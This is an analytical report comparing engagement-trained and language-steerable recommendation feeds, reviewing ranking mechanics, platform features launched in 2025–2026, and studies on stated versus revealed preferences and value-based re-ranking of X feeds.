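# Do language-steerable recommendation feeds serve users better than engagement-trained ones?

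## How recommendation feeds rank, and how users can now instruct them

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as YouTube, Instagram or X selects for each user. Most large platforms use engagement-trained feeds, in which software learns from past behavior to predict whether a user will click, watch, like or share an item, and ranks items mainly by those predictions. Since late 2025, several platforms have also let users write, in ordinary words, what they would like to see more or less of. A feed is language-steerable if its selection or order changes in response. Whether language-steerable feeds serve people better depends on what engagement-trained feeds get wrong about users and on which of several meanings of "better" is used.

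### Retrieval, ranking and the weighted sum

A recommender usually works in two stages. Retrieval quickly and roughly searches the full stock of items, which can number in the billions, and selects a few hundred or thousand candidates. Ranking then scores each candidate more carefully and puts them in order. Some systems add a re-ranking step that reorders the items already chosen. If a user writes a request for pottery videos and retrieval finds none, none will appear in the feed, because the later steps can only reorder the candidates that retrieval selected.

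The usual score is a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write it as

score(u, i) = w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + … 

where u is the user, i is the item, each f is a signal such as the predicted probability that this user will like this item, and each w is the weight the platform puts on that signal. Suppose a like has weight 1 and a share has weight 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.45 and goes first, although the user is much less likely to like it. The weights therefore carry a good deal of the platform's judgment about what counts. (CTRL-Rec itself adds one more term to the sum, for how well an item fits what the user has asked for in writing.)

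Platforms typically choose the weights by A/B test, randomly assigning users to two versions of the live product and comparing the results. The best public account of this practice is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a daylong workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented. Tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks. Platforms would like to maximize retention, meaning whether people keep returning over months, but finding the weights that do this takes many large and long experiments, and the participants reached no consensus on how to find them.

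Engagement ranking keeps people on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. When Facebook tried a semi-chronological feed in 2018, time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

Feeds rank on more than clicks, as people with long experience of working in and studying large platforms argue in Lawfare. The full formula often has hundreds of extra terms, including scores for an item's quality regardless of who is looking at it. These can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time dropped by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. When Facebook removed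 quality terms for a random set of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, a short test would have favored the version that produced less engagement in the long run.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. They then trained models to predict the answers of users who had not responded. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak. Across the industry, the use of surveys as a ranking signal remains "far from pervasive", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has studied feed design. "Engagement-trained" is therefore a fair name for these feeds, as long as it means that they rank items mainly by predicted behavior.

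### Three kinds of preference

Revealed preference is what a person's behavior suggests they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the clicks, shares and likes that ranking algorithms typically optimize. Stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in a survey answer or a written request. Reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals and how they use the feed.

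Suppose someone watches political arguments every night. Their revealed preference is for more of them. Offered a text box in a moment of irritation, they write "no politics". After thinking it over at the weekend, they might decide that they do want political news, but from calmer people, and that they want to be asleep by eleven. Their written request was closer than their click history to what they would endorse on reflection, but it still didn't match it. Carroll and colleagues hope that written requests will let people align a feed with reflective preferences that their engagement history misses. That depends on what people write when they have the chance, so testing it requires evidence about real requests.

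### How a longer session can leave someone worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why behavior can be a misleading guide to what people want. It begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. The platform in the paper's model likewise aims only to make users happy, but it makes mistakes because it can observe only what they do.

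The model treats the user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and the user goes through items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. After each item, there is a probability q that the deliberate self still has an interest in continuing. While that interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. For each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

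A session then has two parts. In the first the deliberate self is getting something out of it. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net gain of v − W on each. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as items keep catching the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

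expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the first quantity and lowers the second. The deliberate self foresees this and opens the app only if it expects a net benefit.

For example, let W = 1 and v = 1.5, so each item the user wants is worth half a unit more than the alternative. Feeds A and B both have q = 0.9, which gives ten wanted items per session. They differ only in moreishness, with p = 0.2 for A and p = 0.8 for B. Feed C is as moreish as A, but the deliberate self stays interested in it for longer (q is about 0.927).

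| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 4.75 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| C | 13.75 | 0.25 | 14 | 6.6 |

An A/B test of A against B, scored by session length, favors B because its sessions are 37% longer, but the user keeps about a fifth of the benefit. A test of B against C shows no difference, although C is more than six times as good for the user. If the platform keeps raising p from B, sessions lengthen until p reaches five sixths, where the average session is 15 items long and the net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the user stops opening the app. The platform therefore sees sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly leaves, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who go "cold turkey".

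Engagement can also diverge from benefit without moreishness. Content can hold people for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches what one short video could. But engagement can be a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, because maximizing session length then comes close to maximizing benefit. Moreish items can also be the more enjoyable ones, in which case reducing p to zero would hurt the user too.

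The model is theoretical, uses no data from any platform, and leaves out habit, which may matter a great deal. It also assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones, and someone who enjoys an aimless hour of videos might reasonably disagree. Still, it shows that better intentions and cleverer analysis of session lengths won't solve the problem. Two feeds can produce the same session length with opposite effects on the user, so the platform needs some other kind of information.

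A written request may better reflect what a user wants on reflection, because writing a sentence takes more deliberation than scrolling past a video. But a request mostly determines the subject of the videos, so a platform could honor a request for woodworking and still fill the feed with whichever woodworking videos are hardest to stop watching.

### Where users can write instructions today

Threads, Meta's app for short text posts, launched Dear Algo in February 2026. Users write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it applies it to their own feed too, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A private version, Your Algo, followed on June 16 and lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon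 News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026). It opened in the United States, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. On Instagram, Meta offers Your Algorithm, a list of interests that users can edit. It reached Facebook in October, according to Sunil's *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (2026).

Keverenge (2026) reports in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* that YouTube began testing a "Your Custom Feed" button with some users in 2025 and announced the full feature in September 2026. The rollout started on October 22. A viewer describes a topic, a type of content or a mood, and YouTube builds a separate feed that the viewer can save and return to. According to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, ordinary users can have three feeds and paying users eight,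 feeds expire after 30 days without use, and only signed-in viewers in the United States using English have access. Dear Algo on Threads changes the feed a person already reads for a few days, whereas a YouTube viewer has to remember to open the custom feed each time.

X has released less than its owner promised. In 2025 Elon Musk announced that users would be able to adjust their timelines by asking Grok, the company's chatbot, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. In April 2026 X launched custom timelines that use Grok to sort posts, but users pick them from a menu of more than 75 topics. The menu gives users some control but does not make the feed language-steerable. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported that early access went to paying subscribers on iPhones, and that X added a way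 to snooze topics on the main feed the same day.

Many users may never write an instruction. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch the controls over ranking, not counting the choice of whom to follow. They quote an internal Meta document that shows how strong defaults are. Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Some participants at the workshop already thought that a natural-language assistant might help, because people's wishes are too varied for any fixed set of buttons. They also worried that users who ignore a button are unlikely to write a sentence. Tech and Social Cohesion is more hopeful, citing studies in which people with better controls reported more satisfaction and trust. Those studies show how people feel about a tool that a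 researcher has given them, but not how many would look for it on their own.

### What "serves users better" can mean

The claim that a steerable feed is better for users can mean five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

- The feed does what the user asked. Researchers can check this by rating the items before and after a request. It sounds like a low bar, but platforms have missed it. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation on a Facebook user with health anxiety who asked for less distressing medical content more than 100 times and went on getting it.
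- The user feels in control. Questionnaires measure this one, and a text box could raise the score without changing the feed much.
- The user is satisfied, either with particular items or with the platform as a whole. Answers about items shift with the wording: "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different results. Satisfaction with the platform barely moves. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking in 2018 around what it called meaningful social interaction, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.
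- The user later regrets less of the time, or feels better in general. Regret has a natural measure in the Kleinberg model, the gap between the time people wanted to spend and the time they did spend. It is four items a session in feed B and a quarter of an item in feed A. It makes a poor target by itself, since someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it.
- The user comes back. Returning is more informative than staying, because opening the app is more often a deliberate act than watching one more video. Habit can bring people back too.

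General wellbeing is the hardest of these to shift. Cunningham and colleagues report that, over one to six months, even large changes to ranking usually move broad measures of wellbeing or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a small fraction of the typical difference between people. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the same 2018 change and found no difference in wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Narrower harms are easier to reduce. Hiding like counts on Instagram cut reports of negative social comparison by 2%, though it also had no effect on general wellbeing.

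### The experiment that would settle it

To test the two kinds of feed directly, a platform would randomly assign a large number of users, half to a steerable feed and half to the ordinary engagement-trained one, with both drawing on the same stock of items. It would run the trial for months, because early results reversed in the YouTube and Facebook cases above. It would measure wellbeing and regret in both groups at the start, during the trial and at the end, along with satisfaction and return visits. It would compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never write a request, since people who write requests are likely to differ from those who don't.

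Low uptake greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group. If only one person in twenty in the steerable group ever writes a request, and each of them gains 0.05 standard deviations, the average gain across the group is 0.0025. The trial would then need about 2.5 million people in each group, and only the platforms could run one that large.

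A cheaper design would have every participant write a request on joining, then apply the requests of a randomly chosen half. This would remove the uptake problem and separate the effect of the changed feed from the pleasure of being asked. But it would no longer measure what happens when a platform adds a text box and leaves people to find it.

Neither version would detect effects that pass through other people. If millions of viewers start steering their feeds, creators will make different things, and viewers in both groups will see the result. Rijo notes that YouTube is still tracking how custom feeds affect creators' views and revenue. Platforms routinely run long comparisons of this kind but publish few of them. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that a model law drafted by the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends public holdout testing, which keeps a group of users off a new ranking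 system so that outsiders can evaluate what it does.

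## Ranking by what people say they want: the Twitter audit and the ideal-preference experiment

The text boxes that platforms have launched since late 2025 rest on an older idea that a feed ordered by what people say they want would differ from one ordered by what they click, and would serve them better. Two research teams had tested that idea by 2023. Their participants stated their preferences by rating single posts or articles, not by writing requests.

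Milli and colleagues audited the ranking on Twitter (now X), then worked out what each person's timeline would have contained if it had been selected using that person's own ratings. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which they recommended one news article to each participant, chosen to match either what the person wanted to read or what the person would ideally want to read.

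### How the audit collected its tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site that pays people to participate in studies. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for them, and an overlay kept them from reading those tweets early. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

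A survey then showed both sets of tweets in one shuffled list. For each tweet, participants judged how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part in up to four rounds, and Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 usable responses from 806 people.

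The chronological tweets are the baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the audit measures what the algorithm adds to that choice. The algorithm still partly influences the baseline, since people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

### What the algorithm picked, and whether people wanted it

Readers judged that 62% of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one. For hostility toward the author's political opponents, the figures were 44% and 37%. Milli and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 the questions about the tweets themselves, in case readers were misjudging authors they disagreed with, and found much the same pattern. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, a separate audit from early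 2023 by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, also found that the algorithm amplified emotional tweets.

The effect on readers was smaller but in the same direction. The algorithm's political tweets made them at least slightly angry 51% of the time, against 47% for the chronological ones. They felt worse about the opposing side after 38% of the algorithm's political tweets, against 34%. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm's picks would leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests whether its rankings bring users back. Across all tweets, readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness, after the algorithm's picks.

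People said they wanted 65% of the algorithm's tweets, slightly more than the 63% they wanted of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, they wanted 56% of the algorithm's picks and 60% of the chronological ones. They said outright that they didn't want 22% of the algorithm's political picks, compared with 16% of the chronological ones.

The audit therefore doesn't prove that people prefer a chronological feed, but it suggests that how much people read is a poor measure of what they want. In Twitter's own long-running comparison, people on a chronological feed saw far fewer posts. If reading more meant wanting more, the algorithm's tweets should have come out well ahead when people rated tweets one by one. They came out ahead by only two percentage points overall, and the algorithm's political tweets did worse than the chronological feed's.

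### Rebuilding the timeline from people's own ratings

Milli and colleagues then constructed a third timeline for each participant, in an exploratory analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They pooled the tweets the person had rated from both sources and scored a yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and a no as −1. Where one tweet quoted or replied to another, they treated the pair as one item and averaged the two scores. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random.

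The pool was small. The paper's figure is about twenty tweets, but the two original timelines shared 2.35 on average, so there were closer to eighteen different ones. People said yes to roughly 64% of what they saw, which gave the average person about eleven wanted tweets for ten places. For many participants, the ranking must have meant removing the tweets they didn't want and then dropping one or two wanted ones at random. It couldn't select anyone's favorites because the three-point scale didn't record which wanted tweets they liked most.

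The table shows, in standard deviations, how three timelines differed from the chronological one. The last column shows a variant that Milli and colleagues built by subtracting half a point from any tweet that attacked its author's political opponents.

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Own ratings | Own ratings, hostile tweets marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
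| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Readers want tweets like these | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Ranking by ratings removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that the algorithm had added, and readers were much happier with the result. It did not score lower than the chronological timeline on any of the negative measures. This may reflect the pool of candidate tweets more than readers' preferences, since the algorithm had supplied about half of the pool.

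The impressive results in the bottom row carry little information. The same ratings were used to select the tweets and to evaluate the timeline, so it was bound to score well.

### Fewer tweets from the other side

Milli and colleagues traced the drop in partisanship almost entirely to the removal of tweets from the reader's political out-group, the side the reader doesn't belong to. Hostility fell because ranking by what readers said they wanted showed them fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side barely changed, making up 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under Twitter's algorithm.

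Twitter's own ranking did not show users a smaller share of political tweets from the other side than the chronological timeline did. According to Milli and colleagues, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets that left-leaning users saw in the chronological timeline and 16% in the algorithm's. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% in both. The rating-based timeline had the lowest share of out-group tweets of the three.

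This is the evidence behind the worry that steerable feeds will build echo chambers. The published paper refers only to a "potential reinforcement of proattitudinal content", meaning posts that agree with what the reader already thinks. An echo chamber implies more, that people stop seeing other views and become more fixed in their own. The audit measured which tweets would have appeared, not how months of reading them would affect anyone's beliefs. Its closest measure of that was how readers felt about each side after reading, which did not differ significantly between the rating-based timeline and Twitter's algorithm.

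Because the pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, Milli and colleagues also could not tell whether users disliked opponents or just those particular tweets. Someone who would welcome courteous posts from the other party might have rejected every out-group tweet on offer because none was courteous. A platform choosing from millions of posts could offer better ones.

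But some of the preference for one's own side may be deliberate. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined in-groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favor their own race or religion by reflex and correct for it when asked what they want, but favor their own party on purpose. If so, giving users more time to think about their feed won't bring the other party's posts back into it.

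More recent evidence points mildly the other way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. When participants scrolled through a mock feed for one minute, they engaged about equally with reliable and unreliable news sources. When given ten coins to allocate to what they would like in an ideal feed, they put significantly more on the reliable sources. They then arranged posts into a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as a ranking by total engagement did.

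I would not take much reassurance from that. The researchers had deliberately included both sides in the pool of 15 posts, so any ordering would have been fairly mixed. The participants were also choosing for somebody else, and it is easier to pick a balanced feed for another person than to read one yourself.

The variant in the table's last column is more practical. Its half-point penalty never pushes a wanted tweet below one the reader was indifferent to, so it only breaks ties, which were common with eleven wanted tweets for ten places. Milli and colleagues found that this variant satisfied people's ratings just as well, halved the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents to 17%, and avoided the tilt toward the reader's own side. But the researchers chose the penalty themselves, and no participant had asked for less hostility toward their opponents. Letting users choose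 such values themselves requires a different kind of system, which other researchers have since built for X.

### Nobody lived with the rebuilt timeline

Milli and colleagues computed the third timeline after the surveys were in, so no participant ever scrolled through it. The anger and happiness figures are averages of people's reactions to single tweets, which they were paid to read in a shuffled list with a questionnaire under each one. These averages can't show whether people using this timeline would have stayed for less time, come back the next day, or felt better by the end of the month.

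The calculation also used each person's actual rating of every candidate tweet, which no platform has. A working system would have to predict those ratings, and the little that platforms have disclosed suggests that such predictions are weak. For this pool of tweets, the audit therefore shows roughly the best that ranking by ratings could do at giving people tweets they want, and a real system would do worse.

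The participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). A few minutes' irritation with the other party also may not last. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month comparison of alternative rankings, but those feeds followed the researchers' rules rather than users' stated wishes.

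### What people want to read and what they would ideally want to read

The audit asked people what they wanted, while Khambatta and colleagues distinguished between what people are drawn to (their actual preferences) and what they wish they were drawn to (their ideal preferences). For example, a person can be drawn to political clickbait but wish they were drawn to sober reporting. Ideal preferences are closer to what this report calls reflective preferences, though people do only so much reflecting when they give a quick answer on a slider.

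To measure both actual and ideal preferences, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Each post had two questions under it, answered on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" Participants also said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later.

The researchers set aside ten articles that had produced large gaps between the two answers. They then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal scores for those ten from the read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42. The predictions were moderately accurate. At least 55% of the time, the article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three, compared with 30% for a random pick.

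In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 articles. They weren't asked about their ideal preferences, so the models inferred these from their answers, using the first group's responses. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three recommendations from the ten remaining articles: the one predicted to best match their actual preferences, the one predicted to best match their ideal preferences, or a random one. Participants rated the recommendation and chose whether to read that article or a random one instead. Everyone then read the recommended article, regardless of their choice.

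Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random one on every measure. The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. Scores are on a seven-point scale unless the table shows a percentage or dollars.

| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
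| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Recommendation was helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on the ideal-preference article and enjoyed it less, but said it did them more good. Khambatta and colleagues had preregistered eleven predictions, and ten held up. The eleventh, that people with the actual-preference article would be more interested in reading similar articles in future, did not. The researchers did not ask about regret. The nearest measure is time well spent, on which people rated the ideal-preference article about 0.4 of a point higher.

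The gains in feeling better off are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The extra 35 cents a month people said they would pay is less reliable, because nobody had to pay, people named their price before reading the article, and almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. The difference in willingness to return, which a company running a real platform would care about most, is small.

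The design is also somewhat circular. For example, the ideal model tended to recommend articles about personal finance, which people think they ought to read. When asked afterward whether such an article made them better off, they may rely on the same sense of what is good for them. Participants could therefore say the article helped without having gained anything from it, and only a later measure, such as whether they saved any money, could show whether it had.

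Khambatta and colleagues also made everyone read the article, so that the comparison wouldn't be limited to people who wanted to read it. They found that the benefit did not depend on whether the person had chosen to read it. On a live feed, though, people benefit only from the articles they open. Suppose that a score of 1 means no benefit, and that people who would click benefit as much as everyone else. The actual-preference article then gives 2.20 points of benefit to 52% of people, or 1.14 per recommendation. The ideal-preference article gives 2.91 points to 40%, or 1.16. On these rough assumptions, the ideal-preference article's advantage nearly disappears. It would return if people learned to trust the recommendations and clicked more, or if they used the time saved by not clicking for something better.

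In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the harm builds up over a session, so a test with one article per person is also too short to detect it.

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment or published a critique of it, so its result has thin support given how often arguments about feeds draw on it.

### Ratings inside live feeds since 2025

Platforms have meanwhile used ratings at a scale that neither team could reach. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Meta trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond, and uses the predictions in both retrieval and the final ranking. When Meta's earlier rules for guessing a person's interests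 flagged a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%.

In Meta's A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, whereas Khambatta and colleagues saw the opposite. The wording of the survey question probably explains much of the difference. Meta asked about interest, so its feed became more interesting and people used it more, but a video can match someone's interests perfectly and still be one they wish they hadn't watched.

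*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compares three survey questions to find which best predicts whether people return to the platform. Viewers in 18 countries answered questions about single videos: whether the video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the last question predicted next-day return better than answers to the other two or engagement signals such as likes. Adding predicted answers to that question to the ranking raised engagement and retention in a 14-day A/B test.

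The three questions only partly overlap. When Bakhshi and colleagues compared users' average answers within types of content, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time and at 0.58 with answers about interests. A platform that ranks by stated preferences therefore has to decide which preference to ask about. Here the company chose the question by how well it served retention, and nobody in either project measured wellbeing.

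### From a rating to a written request

Both 2023 studies support the premise of language steering, because what people say they want differs from what they click by enough to change which posts they would see. But the studies can't show how much would be lost if people wrote requests instead of rating posts. A person rating a tweet can respond to its tone, its author or a joke without having to say which, but to write a request they have to know what they want, put it into words, and rely on software to recognize it in posts that neither has seen yet. The audit had a rating for every candidate tweet, whereas a request such as "less outrage, more local news" would have to replace thousands of ratings.

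Requests can also express preferences that ratings can't. In the audit, a conservative who wanted to hear from thoughtful liberals couldn't say so if the pool contained none. With a text box, they could ask, and the platform could look for some if the request reached retrieval. They could also ask to see no liberals at all. The out-group result is a reason to watch for requests to exclude the other side, but it doesn't show how common they would be.

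*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender can't learn from behavior which of their own desires people would rather not act on, so it would almost have to ask them. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues suggests that it may not have to ask everyone. They asked 898 people about their ideals, and the answers were enough to make useful guesses about thousands of others, who had only said what they would read now and what they would save. This could matter a good deal if most users never type anything into a text box. The guesses would be worst for people with unusual ideals, who also have the most to gain from writing their own instructions.

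What users write in the box will depend on how the question is worded. "What do you want to see more of?" is close to the audit's question, and people may well answer it with their actual preferences, including clickbait. Asking what they would be glad to have seen by the end of the week might draw out answers closer to their ideal preferences. A platform could easily test this by giving each wording to a random half of its users and comparing their requests.

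## Re-ranking X by values that users choose

In the Twitter audit, the researchers decided to mark down hostile tweets. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, let users make that kind of decision. They built a browser extension for X that offers a library of 78 values, such as "Wisdom" and "Adding humor", and reorders the feed by the ones a user picks. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users reorder their feeds by 19 values from psychology and tested whether people could recognize the result. Users of both systems choose from a menu, so these feeds are not strictly language-steerable. But a language model still has to judge whether each post expresses a value such as wisdom, much as it would judge whether a post fits a written request.

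### How the extension reorders the feed

Outside researchers can't change X's ranking, but on the web version a browser extension can change the feed after X sends it and before the user sees it. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe an extension that intercepts the posts X returns, sends them to the researchers' server for scoring, and passes them to the page in a new order. The experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used the same technique, but the researchers, rather than users, chose what to move.

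Alexandria begins by silently scrolling through the user's For You feed, the one X's algorithm selects, until it has about 70 posts. The language model GPT-4o-mini then rates each post on every value the user has switched on, with 0 for absent, 1 for weakly present and 2 for strongly present. The user gives each value a weight of up to 1 to see more of it, or down to −1 to see less. A post's score is

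score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the model's rating and each w is the user's weight. This has the same form as a platform's weighted sum, but the user sets the weights and there is no term for predicted engagement.

Suppose a user gives knowledge a weight of 1 and humor a weight of 0.8. A thorough explanation of a court ruling, rated 2 for knowledge and 0 for humor, scores 2. A very funny post with a little information, rated 1 for knowledge and 2 for humor, scores 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and goes first. A user who doesn't want that order can lower the weight on humor. The extension re-ranks the posts whenever the user changes a setting or scrolls for more, which takes five to ten seconds each time.

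The model's ratings are decent but uneven across values. Kolluri and colleagues had five people rate 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model's ratings matched theirs on whether a value was present 81% of the time, ranging from 69% for "Restraint" to 100% for "Biological and Physiological Needs". Its ratings were usually closer to the human average than a single person's were, which is reassuring about the model but also means that people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

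### A library of 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues started with 145 values from six published lists. Three of the lists came from general psychology and the other three from research on recommenders, Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. They dropped values that a model could not identify from a single post, leaving 111, and then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, leaving 78.

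One of the values they dropped was "Diversity of Content". A single post can't be diverse, so no method that scores posts one at a time can give a user a varied feed, even if the user values variety most.

In the first study, 12 people used the extension on their own feeds during an interview, first with one of the six lists and then with the whole library. Ten of them preferred the library, but everyone tried it second, after some practice. Several people hadn't thought of their feeds in terms of values until they saw the menu. One noticed "obedient" on the list, thought of videos about traditional wives, and realized they didn't want those videos.

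The second study randomly gave 44 X users the full library and 213 users one of the six lists. They had ten minutes to adjust their feeds, and re-ranked them about seven times on average. People with the library used nearly half of its values. They tended to raise knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and to lower spam, collectivism and adherence to norms. The extension showed knowledge and collectivism among its first five values, which probably made people more likely to use those two.

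The clearest finding is that people's choices depended on which values they were offered. People who saw "Equality" on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among those who had the whole library, perhaps because the latter could choose "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. A platform that offered only the short list might conclude that its users cared a lot about equality, when many were using it to stand in for something more specific.

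The library also had counterparts for 55 of the 84 answers that named a value missing from the short lists. Answers without a counterpart included "great wealth accumulation" and "queerness". Kolluri and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off with a re-ranked feed, and ten minutes would have been too short to find out.

### Whether people can recognize a value-ranked feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users could notice the effect of such a control, since it is of little use if they can't. They used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and personal achievement, tend to conflict. The language model GPT-4o rated each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values, and the post's score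 was again the weighted sum of its ratings. Posts with equal scores stayed in X's original order.

In the first study, 141 American X users filled in a 57-question survey that measured how important each value was to them. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's For You feed and made two feeds of 20 posts. One had the posts that scored highest on one of the person's top values, and the other had the posts X ranked highest. Participants saw the feeds side by side without labels and said which contained more of the named value. Each person did this for four different values.

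Participants chose correctly in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. If they either recognized the feed or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 52% of trials. Accuracy was 90% for caring and 47% for "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people), although only 17 trials tested the latter.

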